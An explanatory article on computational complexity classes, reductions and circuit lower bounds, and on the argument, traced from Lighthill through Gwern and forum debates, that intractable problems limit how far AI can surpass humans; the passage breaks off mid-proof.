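# Exponential-time problems and the practical limits of AI

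## Running time, input size and the classes of hard problems

Computational complexity theory studies how much time and memory computers need to solve problems, and how fast those needs grow with the size of the problem. Some problems remain practical to solve even when the input is enormous. For many others, every known method becomes impractical even at modest input sizes, and for a few, mathematicians have proved that every possible method does. Writers on artificial intelligence often cite these facts as a limit on what an AI could achieve, however intelligent it became. The argument depends on a small set of technical terms, several of which have narrower meanings than they do in ordinary English.

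### Running time as a function of input size

In complexity theory, a problem is a general question together with all the inputs it covers. For example, "given a whole number, is it prime?" is a problem, and "is 91 prime?" is one instance of it. An algorithm solves a problem if it gives the right answer on every input, and its running time is the number of basic steps it takes. Theorists write running time as a function of the input size, n, which is the length of the input's description, such as the number of cities on a tour or variables in a formula. Two inputs of the same size can take very different numbers of steps, so the usual convention, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, is to use the worst-case running time t(n), the largest number of steps the algorithm takes on any input of size n.

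When the input to an algorithm is a number, the input size is the number of digits needed to write it. Trial division looks for the divisors of a number x by trying every smaller whole number, which takes about x divisions. A number with n binary digits can be close to 2^n, so trial division takes exponential time in the length of the input. Sixty binary digits, for example, are enough to write the age of the universe in seconds. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers needs only about five divisions per decimal digit, so it is practical even for numbers hundreds of digits long.

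Theorists compare running times with big-O notation. A running time is O(f(n)) if there are a constant c and a size n₀ such that the running time is less than c × f(n) for every n ≥ n₀. An algorithm that takes 3n^2 + 50n steps is therefore O(n^2), since the total is below 4n^2 for every n above 50. A running time of n^3/1000 is not O(n^2), because n/1000 eventually exceeds any constant. The notation gives only an upper bound, and it leaves out the constant c and the running times on inputs smaller than n₀, either of which can determine whether a program is usable.

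An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time stays below a constant multiple of some fixed power of the input size n, such as n^3. It runs in exponential time if each extra unit of input multiplies the running time by a fixed factor, as in 2^n. The table gives the time each kind of algorithm would need on a machine that performs 10^18 steps a second.

| Input size n | Method taking n^3 steps | Method taking 2^n steps |
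|---|---|---|
| 60 | under a trillionth of a second | about 1 second |
| 80 | under a trillionth of a second | 14 days |
| 100 | a trillionth of a second | about 40,000 years |
| 1,000,000 | 1 second | a number of years about 301,000 digits long |

The machine in the table is realistic. It is a little under half as fast as LineShine in Shenzhen, the fastest listed supercomputer in November 2026, which reached 2.198 × 10^18 calculations a second, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

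A machine a thousand times faster lets the n^3 method handle inputs ten times as large in the same time, but it raises the 2^n method's limit only from 60 to 70. *Intractable problems*, a University of Illinois course text, illustrates the exponential case with password guessing. If a computer could try every 40-bit password in 1976, and computing power has doubled every two years since, a computer in 2026 could try every 65-bit password.

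Theorists conventionally call polynomial-time algorithms efficient and exponential-time ones inefficient. Some growth rates, such as n^(log n), are neither polynomial nor exponential. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, defends the convention partly because it is convenient. Almost no detail of how a machine is built can move a problem across the line (quantum computers may be an exception), and a polynomial-time program that calls another polynomial-time program still runs in polynomial time. He concedes that an algorithm taking 1.00000001^n steps would be far quicker in practice than one taking n^10000, but answers that, across the problems people have studied, polynomial-time algorithms have usually been fast enough and exponential-time ones too slow. That is a good reason to use the distinction as a rule of thumb, though it doesn't guarantee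 that any particular algorithm will fit the pattern.

### P and NP

A complexity class is a set of problems that computers can solve, or whose solutions they can check, within a given limit on time or memory. Most standard classes consist of yes-or-no questions.

P is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. An everyday example is deciding whether there is a driving route shorter than 20 kilometres between two addresses. Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Computational foundations of the human world*, include finding shortest paths, sorting a list and multiplying matrices among their examples of P.

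NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one that quickly. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, give the example of Sudoku, where filling in the grid can be slow but checking a completed grid takes seconds. The theory applies to Sudoku on grids of any size, not just the single size used in newspapers. NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial", and Aaronson warns against the common misreading "non-polynomial". Every problem in P is also in NP, because anyone who can solve a problem quickly can check an answer by solving it again. In early December 2026, it was still an open question whether the two classes are the same, which would mean that any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

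### Reductions, NP-hardness and NP-completeness

Theorists compare the hardness of problems using reductions. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a method of solving A that uses a solver for B as one of its operations. The University of Illinois text gives the example of reducing addition to counting. To find x + y, count y up by one and x down by one, and repeat until x reaches zero; y is then the sum. When theorists use reductions to compare hardness, they require the reduction itself to run in polynomial time. This one doesn't, since a 30-digit x could need nearly 10^30 rounds.

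One reduction that qualifies turns map colouring into a problem about logic. The map colouring problem asks whether three colours are enough to colour a given map so that no two neighbouring countries match. The reduction gives each country three true-or-false variables, such as "France is red", "France is green" and "France is blue". One clause per country requires it to be red, green or blue, and three clauses per border rule out both neighbours being red, both being green or both being blue. A colouring exists exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause, and the true variables give the colouring. If a country gets two colours, either will do. A map with 50 countries and 120 borders becomes a formula with 150 variables and 410 clauses, which a computer can write out in an instant.

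Deciding whether such a formula has a satisfying assignment is the Boolean satisfiability problem, or SAT. In 3-SAT, each clause has three terms. Because of the reduction, a fast algorithm for SAT would give a fast algorithm for map colouring, so if no polynomial-time algorithm exists for map colouring, none exists for SAT. To show that a new problem is hard, one reduces a known hard problem to it. People often reverse the direction, but reducing the new problem to a hard one does not show that the new problem is hard.

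A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time. One example is the travelling salesman problem, in which a courier must find the shortest tour that visits every address on a list and returns to the depot. Variants of it also come up in microchip manufacture, X-ray crystallography and computational biology, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory*.

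A problem is NP-complete if it is both NP-hard and in NP. The courier's problem becomes NP-complete when the courier asks only whether some tour is at most 500 kilometres long. Anyone can check a proposed tour against that limit by adding up the distances. For the original question, which was to find the shortest tour, there is no known quick way to confirm that a proposed tour is the shortest.

SAT was the first problem proved NP-complete, in the early 1970s. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, puts the number of known NP-complete problems in the tens of thousands. In one of Fortnow's examples, an engineer at Meta has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can quickly check a proposed group by looking up its 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group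 that is much faster than trying all the possible groups. NP-complete problems all reduce to one another, so a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them would yield one for all of them.

### EXPTIME

EXPTIME is the class of problems that some algorithm can solve in exponential time, where the exponent may be a polynomial in n, as in 2^(n^2). It contains all of P and NP, because a computer with that much time can try every candidate solution. A problem's membership in EXPTIME therefore shows only that exponential time is enough to solve it. The problems of interest here are the hardest in the class, which are called EXPTIME-complete.

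The familiar example is chess on an n × n board with correspondingly more pieces, where the problem is to decide whether White has a winning strategy from a given position. A Sudoku solution fits on the grid, but a winning strategy must include a reply to everything Black might do, and nobody knows a short way to write one down that a computer could check quickly. Theorists have proved that generalised chess is EXPTIME-complete and that P and EXPTIME are different classes, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it, whether or not P equals NP.

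### The technical sense of "hard"

All of these classes describe the worst case as n grows without limit. An NP-hard problem may have many easy instances. Computational Complexity says that P could differ from NP even if existing solvers work well on the problems people care about.

By the definitions above, ordinary chess is an easy problem because its board has a fixed size. An 8 × 8 board allows an enormous but finite number of positions. In principle, a table could store the right verdict for each one, and looking up an entry would take a fixed amount of time. The table would be absurdly large, but the definitions ignore its size because they concern only how running time grows with the input.

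"Hard" in this sense also has little to do with what people find difficult. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers by the school method takes about a million single-digit multiplications, which would be tedious by hand, but the problem counts as easy because the work grows only as n^2, where n is the number of digits. Sudoku generalized to grids of any size is NP-complete, yet many people solve the standard 9-by-9 puzzles for fun. Many of the things people find hardest, such as writing a good novel or negotiating a ceasefire, have no agreed input size, so they have no complexity class until someone turns them into precise problems.

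### Intractable, undecidable and unpredictable

A problem is intractable if algorithms can solve it but all of them take too long to be useful. Theorists usually equate this with needing more than polynomial time. A computer with unlimited time would solve an intractable problem, but unlimited time would not remove two other kinds of obstacle that are easy to confuse with intractability.

No algorithm can solve an undecidable problem, however much time it is given. The standard example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. If a program H always answered this correctly, a programmer could use it to write another program, D. D would take the text of any program, use H to find out whether that program stops on its own text, and do the reverse, looping forever if the answer is yes and stopping if it is no. When D is given its own text, it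 does the opposite of whatever H answers, so H is wrong, and no such H can exist. The proof rules out a single method that works for every program, but programmers can still establish that a particular program stops, and they do so all the time.

No algorithm can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof in a given formal system such as standard set theory. Kurt Gödel pointed out in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, which Aaronson discusses at length, that the problem becomes decidable if one asks only for proofs of at most n symbols, because a computer can check each of the roughly 2^n possible strings. The problem may still be intractable, since with n = 1000 this search would take longer than the lifetime of the stars. But Gödel saw no evident reason why a much faster method should be impossible, and whether one exists is essentially the P versus NP question. Undecidability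 doesn't rule out a fast method for finding proofs short enough for a mathematician to read, because it applies only when proof length is unlimited.

Long-range weather forecasting is limited by a lack of information, which a faster computer cannot supply. A forecast starts from measurements of the atmosphere, and errors in those measurements grow. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the traditional two-week limit to work from 1966, in which errors in an early global model doubled every five days. At that rate, halving the measurement error extends the forecast by five days. Errors grow even faster in physics-based models that represent smaller scales. In the simulations in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026), the tiniest disturbances grew by orders of magnitude within a day or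 two, so each improvement in measurement precision brought a smaller gain, a problem known as the butterfly effect.

An experiment by Vonich and Hakim separates the effect of information from that of computing time. They took GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, and adjusted the starting conditions of 732 forecasts for 2020 to make each forecast match the weather that followed. Ten-day errors fell by 86% on average, and in a smaller set of longer runs the forecasts kept some skill beyond 30 days. Each longer run took only about four hours on a single graphics processor, but it required data on the following month's weather, which no forecaster has in advance. Whether anyone can find such starting conditions in real time is an open question. The same starting conditions cut errors by at most 21% in a different model, so some of the gain came from compensating for GraphCast's own faults.

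Claims about where such limits lie can be badly wrong, too. Hassanzadeh and colleagues recall an earlier estimate that forecasting the weather from past data alone would take about 10^30 years of records. AI models trained on about 40 years of records now outperform the best physics-based models on many measures. Hassanzadeh and colleagues propose that this is possible because the training data leave out the small, fast motions of the atmosphere, so the models learn how those motions affect the large-scale weather without reproducing their rapid error growth.

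## The argument that hard problems limit AI, premise by premise

Planning deliveries, designing molecules and proving theorems all involve problems that theorists classify as NP-hard or worse. Some writers conclude that even a very intelligent AI would hit the same wall that humans do, and so could never get far ahead of them. Hardness results alone don't establish that. The conclusion depends on five premises:

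1. Size: the instances that matter in practice are large enough for the growth in running time to put them out of reach.
2. Growth: the problems need exponential time, whatever algorithm one uses.
3. Typicality: the instances that come up in practice are as hard as the worst ones of the same size.
4. Exactness: only an exact answer will do.
5. Payoff: an AI that does slightly better than humans on such problems achieves little by it.

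If premises 1 to 4 hold for a task, neither humans nor machines can do it beyond some modest size, and extra computing power raises that size only slightly. Under premise 5, being able to solve slightly larger problems gives only a slight practical advantage. The argument fails for a task if any one premise is false. For example, premise 4 does not hold for a courier company that is happy with a route 1% longer than the best one.

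### The arithmetic of exponential growth

If a method takes b^n steps on an input of size n, for a fixed b above 1, then a computer k times faster can handle inputs log k / log b units larger in the same time. Faster hardware therefore adds the same amount to the solvable size whatever n is, instead of multiplying it. A thousandfold speedup adds about 10 units when the running time is 2^n and about 26 when it is 1.307^n, which is roughly the best growth rate that theorists had proved for a 3-SAT algorithm by 2019. The table adds the 1.307^n method to the earlier comparison, again on a machine that performs 10^18 steps a second.

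| Steps needed | Largest n in one second | Largest n on a machine 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 2^n | about 60 | about 70 |
| 1.307^n | about 155 | about 181 |
| n^3 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |

In both exponential rows, the faster machine raises the limit by about one-sixth. The limit is proportional to the logarithm of the number of steps available. That number rises from 10^18 to 10^21, so the limit grows by a factor of 21/18, whatever the base b.

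A better algorithm helps much more. Switching from a 2^n method to a 1.307^n method raises the limit from 60 to 155 on the same machine. Reaching 155 with the 2^n method would require a machine more than 10^28 times faster. An AI that is good at inventing algorithms could therefore gain far more than one that only runs on more hardware, unless premise 2 holds for every possible algorithm, including undiscovered ones.

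### Strong and weak versions since 1972

People draw both strong and weak conclusions from this arithmetic. The strong claim, that no AI can far exceed humans, requires all five premises to hold for most of the tasks that matter. The weak claim is that some tasks have soft limits, where each further improvement takes much more computation than the last. Someone can hold the weak claim and still expect AI to become vastly more capable than people. Most of the writers discussed below hold something close to the weak claim.

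The basic worry is nearly as old as AI research. In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, to assess the field. Lighthill (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence*, blamed many of the field's disappointments on a "combinatorial explosion" in the number of ways to group the items in a program's store of knowledge as that store grows. Twenty facts have about a million subsets, and forty have about a trillion. In automated theorem proving, he wrote, the explosion was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power". The programs that worked relied on a great deal of human knowledge about a narrow subject, and he concluded that general-purpose AI was as remote as ever. He based his judgment on the record of existing programs and cited no theorems about what any program could do.

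McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, replied that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. A heuristic, in the field's usual sense, is a device for reducing it. Lighthill had recommended computer chess as a way to judge whether the optimists or the pessimists were right. At the time, the best programs played at the level of English county club players. Programs have since surpassed every human player, even though chess on an n × n board provably needs exponential time.

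By 2005 the argument had reached people who worried about superhuman AI. *Re: Complexity tells us to maybe not fear UFAI* (Särelä, 2005) was part of a mailing-list discussion of a proposal by Phil Goetz about unfriendly AI (UFAI). Goetz held that reasoning gets exponentially harder as the number of things to reason about grows. He suggested that an AI limited to a tenth or a hundredth of a human's computing power could not outthink a human, or could do so only very slowly. This is a form of the strong claim, but if difficulty grows as 2^n, a hundredfold cut in computing power lowers the solvable n by only about 7. Särelä argued instead that restricting an AI's hardware would not help much if the problems it was trying to solve had good polynomial-time approximations, or if P equalled NP and the AI discovered this first. He still considered complexity theory important for AI, because many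 interesting problems are NP-hard.

Later writers applied the argument to the "singularity", a hypothetical runaway growth in machine intelligence. Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, argues that an AI could not improve itself explosively, because most real-world problems don't scale linearly. His example is computational chemistry, which is still hard although a dollar buys trillions of times more computing than it did in the 1950s. But nonlinear growth rates differ greatly. The fastest approximate methods he mentions take time proportional to N^2, so a trillionfold gain in computing would allow them to handle systems a million times larger. With a 2^n method, the same gain would allow systems only 40 units larger. Naam also believes that people could build digital minds with human-level or greater reasoning, so his argument is about the pace of progress, not a limit on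 how intelligent machines can become.

Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, likewise expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, but no runaway growth. He argued that exponential improvement in computers is inadequate for problems whose running time grows faster than exponentially. Even on a problem that takes 2^n steps, a computer that doubles in speed every two years can only increase n by one every two years without taking longer. Walsh conceded that much of complexity theory concerns the worst case, while much of AI consists of heuristics that work in practice. But he argued that heuristics have limits too, so there are classes of problems a superhuman intelligence could not solve well "even approximately".

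*Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, takes its examples from daily life: scheduling a meeting for a dozen people, seating guests at a wedding, packing a suitcase, planning a round of errands. It argues that a decent answer often takes little computing to find, but a better one can take a great deal more. Language models do improve when they spend longer thinking, but the charts that show this have a logarithmic axis for computing, and a user can double the computing only so many times before running out of money. Some of the examples are too small to support the argument. According to the post, finding out whether a route for eight errands can be improved takes exponential time, but eight errands have only 40,320 possible orders, and a phone could check them all in a moment.

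Commenters questioned other premises. One objected that a language model needn't solve a packing problem by reasoning when it can call a specialised optimisation program, and that a traveller only wants a good-enough answer. Another asked what supported the claim that strong evidence rules out efficient algorithms for NP-hard problems, and the author answered that "evidence" meant only that nobody had found one. The author also mostly agreed with a well-known opposing essay by the writer Gwern, and concluded that complexity provides "a soft limit in some circumstances". This is the weak claim, much milder than the post's opening claim that even superhuman intelligences will struggle with NP-hard problems.

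Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research lab in 2013, comes closer to the strong claim. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is.*, points out that nobody has defined intelligence precisely enough to prove theorems about what it can achieve. Hardness has a precise definition, and he wants debates about AI risk to start from it. In his view, people who worry about superintelligence assume the machine has godlike computational powers and go straight to asking whether it could seize the power grid. But intractability applies to every solver, however clever, so he expects hard problems to leave AIs "boxed in" just as they do humans. He also suggests that engineers use hard problems to build barriers around AI, as cryptographers do to protect messages, though he acknowledges that nobody has proved P ≠ NP.

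Adams is right that the same theorems apply to humans and machines. But they don't determine how far apart the abilities of the two can be, just as the speed of light doesn't determine how much faster a jet is than a bicycle. To support the strong claim, he would have to show that humans are already close to the limit, and he doesn't estimate how close they are.

### Gwern's reply

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern reconstructs the strong claim in steps. Most tasks that intelligent agents face belong to hard complexity classes. Agents can solve such tasks only at small sizes, so the best agent solves only slightly larger ones than its rivals. It therefore earns only slightly greater rewards, which have small long-term consequences, and the same is true of all AIs combined. Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows, but considers each premise about tasks and rewards questionable or false.

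Gwern criticizes, among others, the technologist Nathan Myhrvold, who argued that people who work on computationally hard mathematics will never run out of work, because theorists have proved that some problems will always be challenging for computers. Myhrvold's examples of impressive AI were chess and Go. Gwern notes that both games are computationally hard in the same sense, and that machines had already mastered them.

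Gwern lists several ways around the claim that real tasks are hard. Some are standard in programming, such as approximating the answer or tuning a method to typical inputs. Gwern gives more weight to changing the task. A self-driving car that sees less well than a human driver can compensate with laser range-finders, and a warehouse owner can paint lines on the floor so that robots can always locate themselves. An AI can also take on problems people rarely attempt, such as working out from a photograph's pixels where it was taken. None of this contradicts a hardness theorem, because the machine is no longer solving the problem the theorem covers.

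Gwern's next objection is that complexity classes leave out constant factors, so two agents can face the same growth rate and still differ enormously in speed. Gwern quotes Scott Aaronson, who points out that robots wouldn't have to solve NP problems in polynomial time to defeat humanity. They would only need imperfect heuristics that are better than the ones humans got from evolution. Gwern adds that careful programming and specialised chips can make a program faster by several orders of magnitude, and that a powerful AI could acquire more computers. The essay suggests that such gains might double the size of input an agent can handle, or raise it tenfold. That is plausible for polynomial-time methods, but for a 2^n method, going from n = 60 to n = 120 takes about 10^18 times as much computing. The gains of thousands or millions of times that Gwern mentions would add only 10 or 20 to n,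 so the objection is weak for tasks where premise 2 holds.

The essay is most persuasive on premise 5, the claim that small margins achieve little. A horse can win a race by a fraction of a second. A shipping company that removes the last 1–2% of inefficiency from its planning has a major advantage over its rivals, because profit margins in the industry are only a few per cent. Small margins also add up over repeated contests. In 2016 the chess engine Komodo had a rating of 3358, against a peak of 2882 for Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player in history. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94% in a single game, from which Gwern calculates that it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. (The calculation treats the expected score as a chance of winning. In chess a draw counts as half a win, so the match figure is only approximate.)

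Gwern also argues from the brains of animals. A cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse but doesn't seem 11 times as clever, and humans have 113 times as many as a cat. Each extra neuron apparently added less intelligence than the one before, but humans have remade the planet and been to the moon. The comparison is impressionistic because Gwern has no common scale for measuring the intelligence of mice, cats and people. It still shows that diminishing returns on each unit of computing can accompany enormous differences in outcomes. The essay ends with a parable in which a worm with 302 neurons argues that larger brains would be a waste because navigating mazes is exponentially difficult.

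The last objection is that AIs could matter through their numbers. A society has to draw on millions of children and train the best for 15 years or more to produce a champion Go player, whereas the Go program AlphaZero can run on any number of suitable computers once a single copy exists. Millions of AIs with human-level abilities would change the world even if none could solve a larger instance of any hard problem than a person can.

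According to Gwern, any one of these objections is enough to destroy the argument. This is fair for the strong claim, which depends on every step. The objections don't refute the weak claim, which Gwern more or less grants, writing that complexity results show at most that "neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent". Establishing a real limit would require a much more detailed analysis that links computing and data to performance on a range of tasks, and that performance to economic or military results.

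### Whether a complexity class is evidence at all

A forecaster might still wonder how much to conclude from a task being NP-hard. A LessWrong post that recommends Gwern's essay and shares its title, *Complexity No Bar to AI*, at first took the extreme position that knowing a problem's complexity class was "approximately zero evidence" for any conclusion about it. *10 quick takes about AGI*, another post on the forum, similarly argues that complexity theory has no practical implications for the bounds on AI or human capabilities, since its results mainly describe how deterministic, fully general methods behave in the limit.

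Commenters on the first post thought this went too far. One said that sorting a list takes about n log n steps, which is strong evidence that it is easy, and that theorists place the simulation of quantum mechanics outside P, which is strong evidence that it is hard. The commenter allowed that there are many exceptions but called complexity "a decent heuristic", especially when one looks at the average difficulty of finding an approximate answer. Another commenter uses complexity classes to reject unpromising designs, arguing for example that nobody will reach general AI by running naive inference on Bayesian networks (webs of linked probabilities), however much computing they use. The same commenter questioned whether randomised algorithms offer a way round hardness, as both Gwern and the post had suggested, because most theorists believe that randomness doesn't enlarge the set of problems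 that computers can solve in polynomial time.

The post's author then withdrew the strong version and deleted parts of the argument. The revised post describes a complexity class as "some evidence" that usually isn't enough unless two or three further assumptions hold.

The commenters had the better case. Knowing that a task is NP-hard is worthless as evidence only if NP-hard tasks turn out to be difficult exactly as often as other tasks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of NP-hard tasks prove unmanageable in practice, compared with 10% of tasks in P. Learning that a task is NP-hard should then raise a forecaster's estimate of the chance that it is unmanageable to 40%, which still leaves it more likely to be manageable than not. The post's example is protein folding, where some people expected little progress because the problem is NP-hard. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has since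 released predicted structures for 200 million proteins. The hardness proofs cover arbitrary chains of molecular units, but DeepMind's program, AlphaFold 2, had to work only on proteins like those found in nature.

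## Bad scaling and hardness at small sizes

A complexity class describes how fast the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input. Premise 1 of the argument that hard problems limit AI concerns how much computation it would take to solve the instances people actually meet. The growth rate alone doesn't determine that amount. Some problems that scale terribly are easy at the sizes that come up in practice, and an algorithm can have an excellent growth rate but be useless even on small inputs.

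### What a growth rate leaves out

Like big-O notation, a complexity class ignores constant factors. If the best algorithm for a problem takes c·g(n) steps, where g is a function such as n^3 or 2^n, the problem is in the same class whether c is a billionth or a billion. Yet the number of steps at n = 50 differs by a factor of 10^18.

The growth rate g also does not determine the running time at any single size. Suppose a program's running time grows as 2^n, and we add a table of the right answers for every input up to size 50. The new program looks up those answers almost at once but still takes about 2^n steps on larger inputs, so its growth rate is unchanged. The same construction works in theory for size 500 or 5,000. So even if a theorem shows that every algorithm for a problem needs exponential time, an algorithm may still run very quickly at size 50. The table would be very large, but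 running time does not measure its size.

The base of the exponential matters too. A method that takes 1.01^n steps is faster than one that takes n^3 steps at every size from 2 to about 2,300. Stockmeyer and Meyer (2002), in *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity of a Small Problem in Logic*, point out that a typical exponential lower bound guarantees only that the base is some number above 1. If the base is only slightly above 1, the bound may not become impractically large until n is enormous. The exponential time hypothesis has the same weakness. It conjectures that 3-SAT takes at least 2^(an) steps for some constant a above zero. With a = 0.0001, the bound for a formula with 100,000 variables would be only 2^10, about a thousand steps, which is less time than a computer needs to read the formula.

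### Chess on one board and on every board

Any problem with a cap on its input size has a finite table of answers, which is why ordinary chess is technically easy. Digulescu observes in *Towards Solving NP-Complete and Other Hard Problems Efficiently in Practice* that such a table exists even for functions that no algorithm can compute in general. Ordinary chess has no growth rate because its board has a fixed size. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein's 1981 proof of EXPTIME-completeness is about chess on n × n boards.

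Even the complexity class of generalised chess depends on how one generalises the game, and the 8 × 8 board does not determine which generalisation is right. In ordinary chess, a player can claim a draw after both sides have made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein dropped that rule, so the length of a game can grow exponentially with the size of the board. If the number of moves may grow only polynomially, the problem falls into PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. PSPACE lies inside EXPTIME and may be smaller.

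Fraenkel used the game of nim to reject the common explanation that chess is difficult because it has so many possible moves. In nim, two players take turns removing as many counters as they like from any one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. With 50 heaps of up to 999 counters each, nim has 10^150 positions, compared with about 10^45 in chess. Yet anyone can play it perfectly with a pencil and paper, by writing the heap sizes in binary, one under another, and always leaving an even number of ones in every column. From heaps of 3, 4 and 5, for example, the winning move is to take two counters from the heap of 3.

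Fraenkel suggests that chess might also have an easy strategy that nobody has found. The 1981 theorem rules out a polynomial-time strategy for chess on n × n boards, but not a simple strategy for the ordinary board. A large number of possibilities makes exhaustive search slow but doesn't show that it is necessary.

### Four combinations

Growth rate and practical difficulty are separate properties, and all four combinations occur.

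| | Easy at a practical size | Hard at a practical size |
|---|---|---|
| **Scales badly** | Exact shortest tour of 20 cities: about 4 × 10^8 steps | Deciding 610-symbol sentences in the logic WS1S: more than 10^125 logic gates |
| **Scales well** | Sorting a million names: about 2 × 10^7 comparisons | Testing a network for a four-point pattern by the general graph-minor method: a constant too large to write out |

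The tour of 20 cities is an instance of the travelling salesman problem. Checking every tour would mean comparing 19!/2, or about 6 × 10^16, routes. Michael Held and Richard Karp published a much faster exact method in 1962. It works because the best way to finish a tour depends only on which cities the traveller has visited and where they are now, not on the order of the visits.

For each set S of visited cities and each city j in S, the method stores the length of the shortest path that starts at home, visits every city in S and ends at j. To find that length, it tries each possible second-to-last city i, adds the distance from i to j to the stored length for the path that covers S without j and ends at i, and keeps the smallest sum. It works from small sets to large ones. There are at most n·2^n combinations of S and j, each with at most n choices of i, so the total is about n^2·2^n steps.

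For 20 cities, this method takes about 4 × 10^8 steps, or under half a second on a laptop that performs a billion steps a second. The same laptop would need about three weeks for 40 cities and 130,000 years for 60. The exponential growth is therefore not a problem for a courier with 20 stops, but it makes this method impractical for a company that wants one tour of 60 stops. Other exact methods can handle many more cities on some maps. Gwern mentions exact solutions for instances with up to 85,900 cities.

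Graph-minor testing is the opposite case. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines. One graph is a minor of another if it can be made from the other by deleting points or lines and merging points joined by a line. Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour proved that, for any fixed graph H, an algorithm can test whether a graph with n points contains H as a minor in time proportional to n^3. Later theorists lowered the exponent.

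The constant makes this method impractical. The computer scientist David Johnson estimated that for a four-point pattern it exceeds a tower of 65,536 twos, meaning 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2 and so on. A tower of only five twos has 19,729 digits. Theorists call a method like this a galactic algorithm, because it would beat simpler methods only on inputs too large ever to occur. But the constant applies to the general method, and some patterns, including four points all joined to one another, have quick tests of their own.

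### Counting gates at a fixed size

A program can store all the answers for one fixed input size in a table, so a fair measure of difficulty at that size has to count the size of the machine as well as its running time. Stockmeyer and Meyer count the logic gates in a circuit, which is a network of gates that takes n bits and produces a yes or a no. Each gate takes two bits and produces one, by an operation such as AND or OR. This count includes any stored table, since the circuit needs gates to hold it.

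Circuit size also limits ordinary programs. A program that runs for T steps unrolls into a circuit with roughly T log T gates. If every circuit for a task needs 10^125 gates, no program of reasonable length can do the task in a feasible number of steps.

Claude Shannon showed in 1949 that most functions need enormous circuits. His argument compares the number of functions with the number of small circuits. A yes-or-no function of n bits assigns an answer to each of 2^n possible inputs, so there are 2^(2^n) such functions, or 65,536 when n = 4. Each gate in a circuit performs one of 16 operations on two inputs, which may be original bits or the outputs of earlier gates, so there are at most (16(n + t)^2)^t circuits with t gates. Many of these differ only in how their gates are numbered, and removing the duplicates leaves roughly t^t.

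If circuits with t gates can compute every function, t^t must be at least about 2^(2^n). Taking logarithms gives t·log₂ t ≥ 2^n, which holds only once t reaches about 2^n/n. Oleg Lupanov proved in 1958 that about 2^n/n gates are also enough for any function, so the estimate is nearly exact for the hardest functions.

For n = 100, the formula gives about 10^28 gates. Circuits with a tenth as many can compute fewer than one in 2^(10^30) of the functions of 100 bits. In this sense, almost every function is hard even at quite small input sizes.

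But the argument doesn't identify any of the hard functions. Nearly all of them have no description much shorter than the full list of their answers, so nobody could state them as tasks. For functions that people can describe and want to compute, proofs of hardness are much weaker. When Stockmeyer and Meyer published in 2002, the best proven lower bound for any problem in NP, on circuits of unrestricted design, was about 3n gates, or 300 gates for a 100-bit input.

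### A logic problem that would need a computer the size of the universe

Stockmeyer and Meyer found a problem people can describe that is provably hard at a small size. The result first appeared in Stockmeyer's 1974 doctoral thesis, and the journal version came out in 2002. By the end of 1973, researchers had already proved exponential lower bounds for several problems, but nobody had worked out in detail the input sizes at which any of those bounds began to matter.

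Their problem is to decide whether sentences in a logic called WS1S (the "weak monadic second-order theory of one successor") are true. These sentences are about the whole numbers from zero upwards and finite sets of them, and can use addition of 1, set membership, and words such as "and", "not", "every" and "some". For example, "For every finite set, some number is not in it" is true. "Some finite set contains 0, and contains x + 1 whenever it contains x" is false, because such a set would be infinite. An algorithm can decide every sentence of this kind, but Meyer had already shown in 1972 that the running time of any such algorithm outgrows 2^n, 2^(2^n) and every taller tower of exponentials of fixed height.

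For the fixed-size result, the two added some shorthand to the logic, such as decimal numbers and the sign ≤. The enlarged language has 63 symbols, so each fits in six bits, and a 610-symbol sentence becomes a 3,660-bit input. They proved that any circuit that correctly identifies the true sentences of up to 610 symbols has more than 10^125 gates. By their calculation, the known universe could hold at most 10^125 protons, even if they were tightly packed. Lipton (2017), in *P=NP*, notes that sentences of this length almost fit into two tweets.

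The proof gives a bound at one exact size because every quantity in it is an explicit number. It goes as follows.

1. Some functions of 430 bits need more than 2^420 gates, by a count like Shannon's. (For this step all gates are of a single type, NAND.) Put all the functions of 430 bits in alphabetical order of their answer tables, and let f be the first that no circuit of 2^420 gates computes.
2. For any 430-bit string x, write a WS1S sentence that is true exactly when f(x) = 1. It amounts to "some function gives 1 on x, has no circuit of 2^420 gates, and comes after only functions that do have one". Finite sets of numbers encode the functions, the circuits and their computations.
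3. Build a translator that turns x into its sentence. Fewer than 2 × 10^11 gates are enough.
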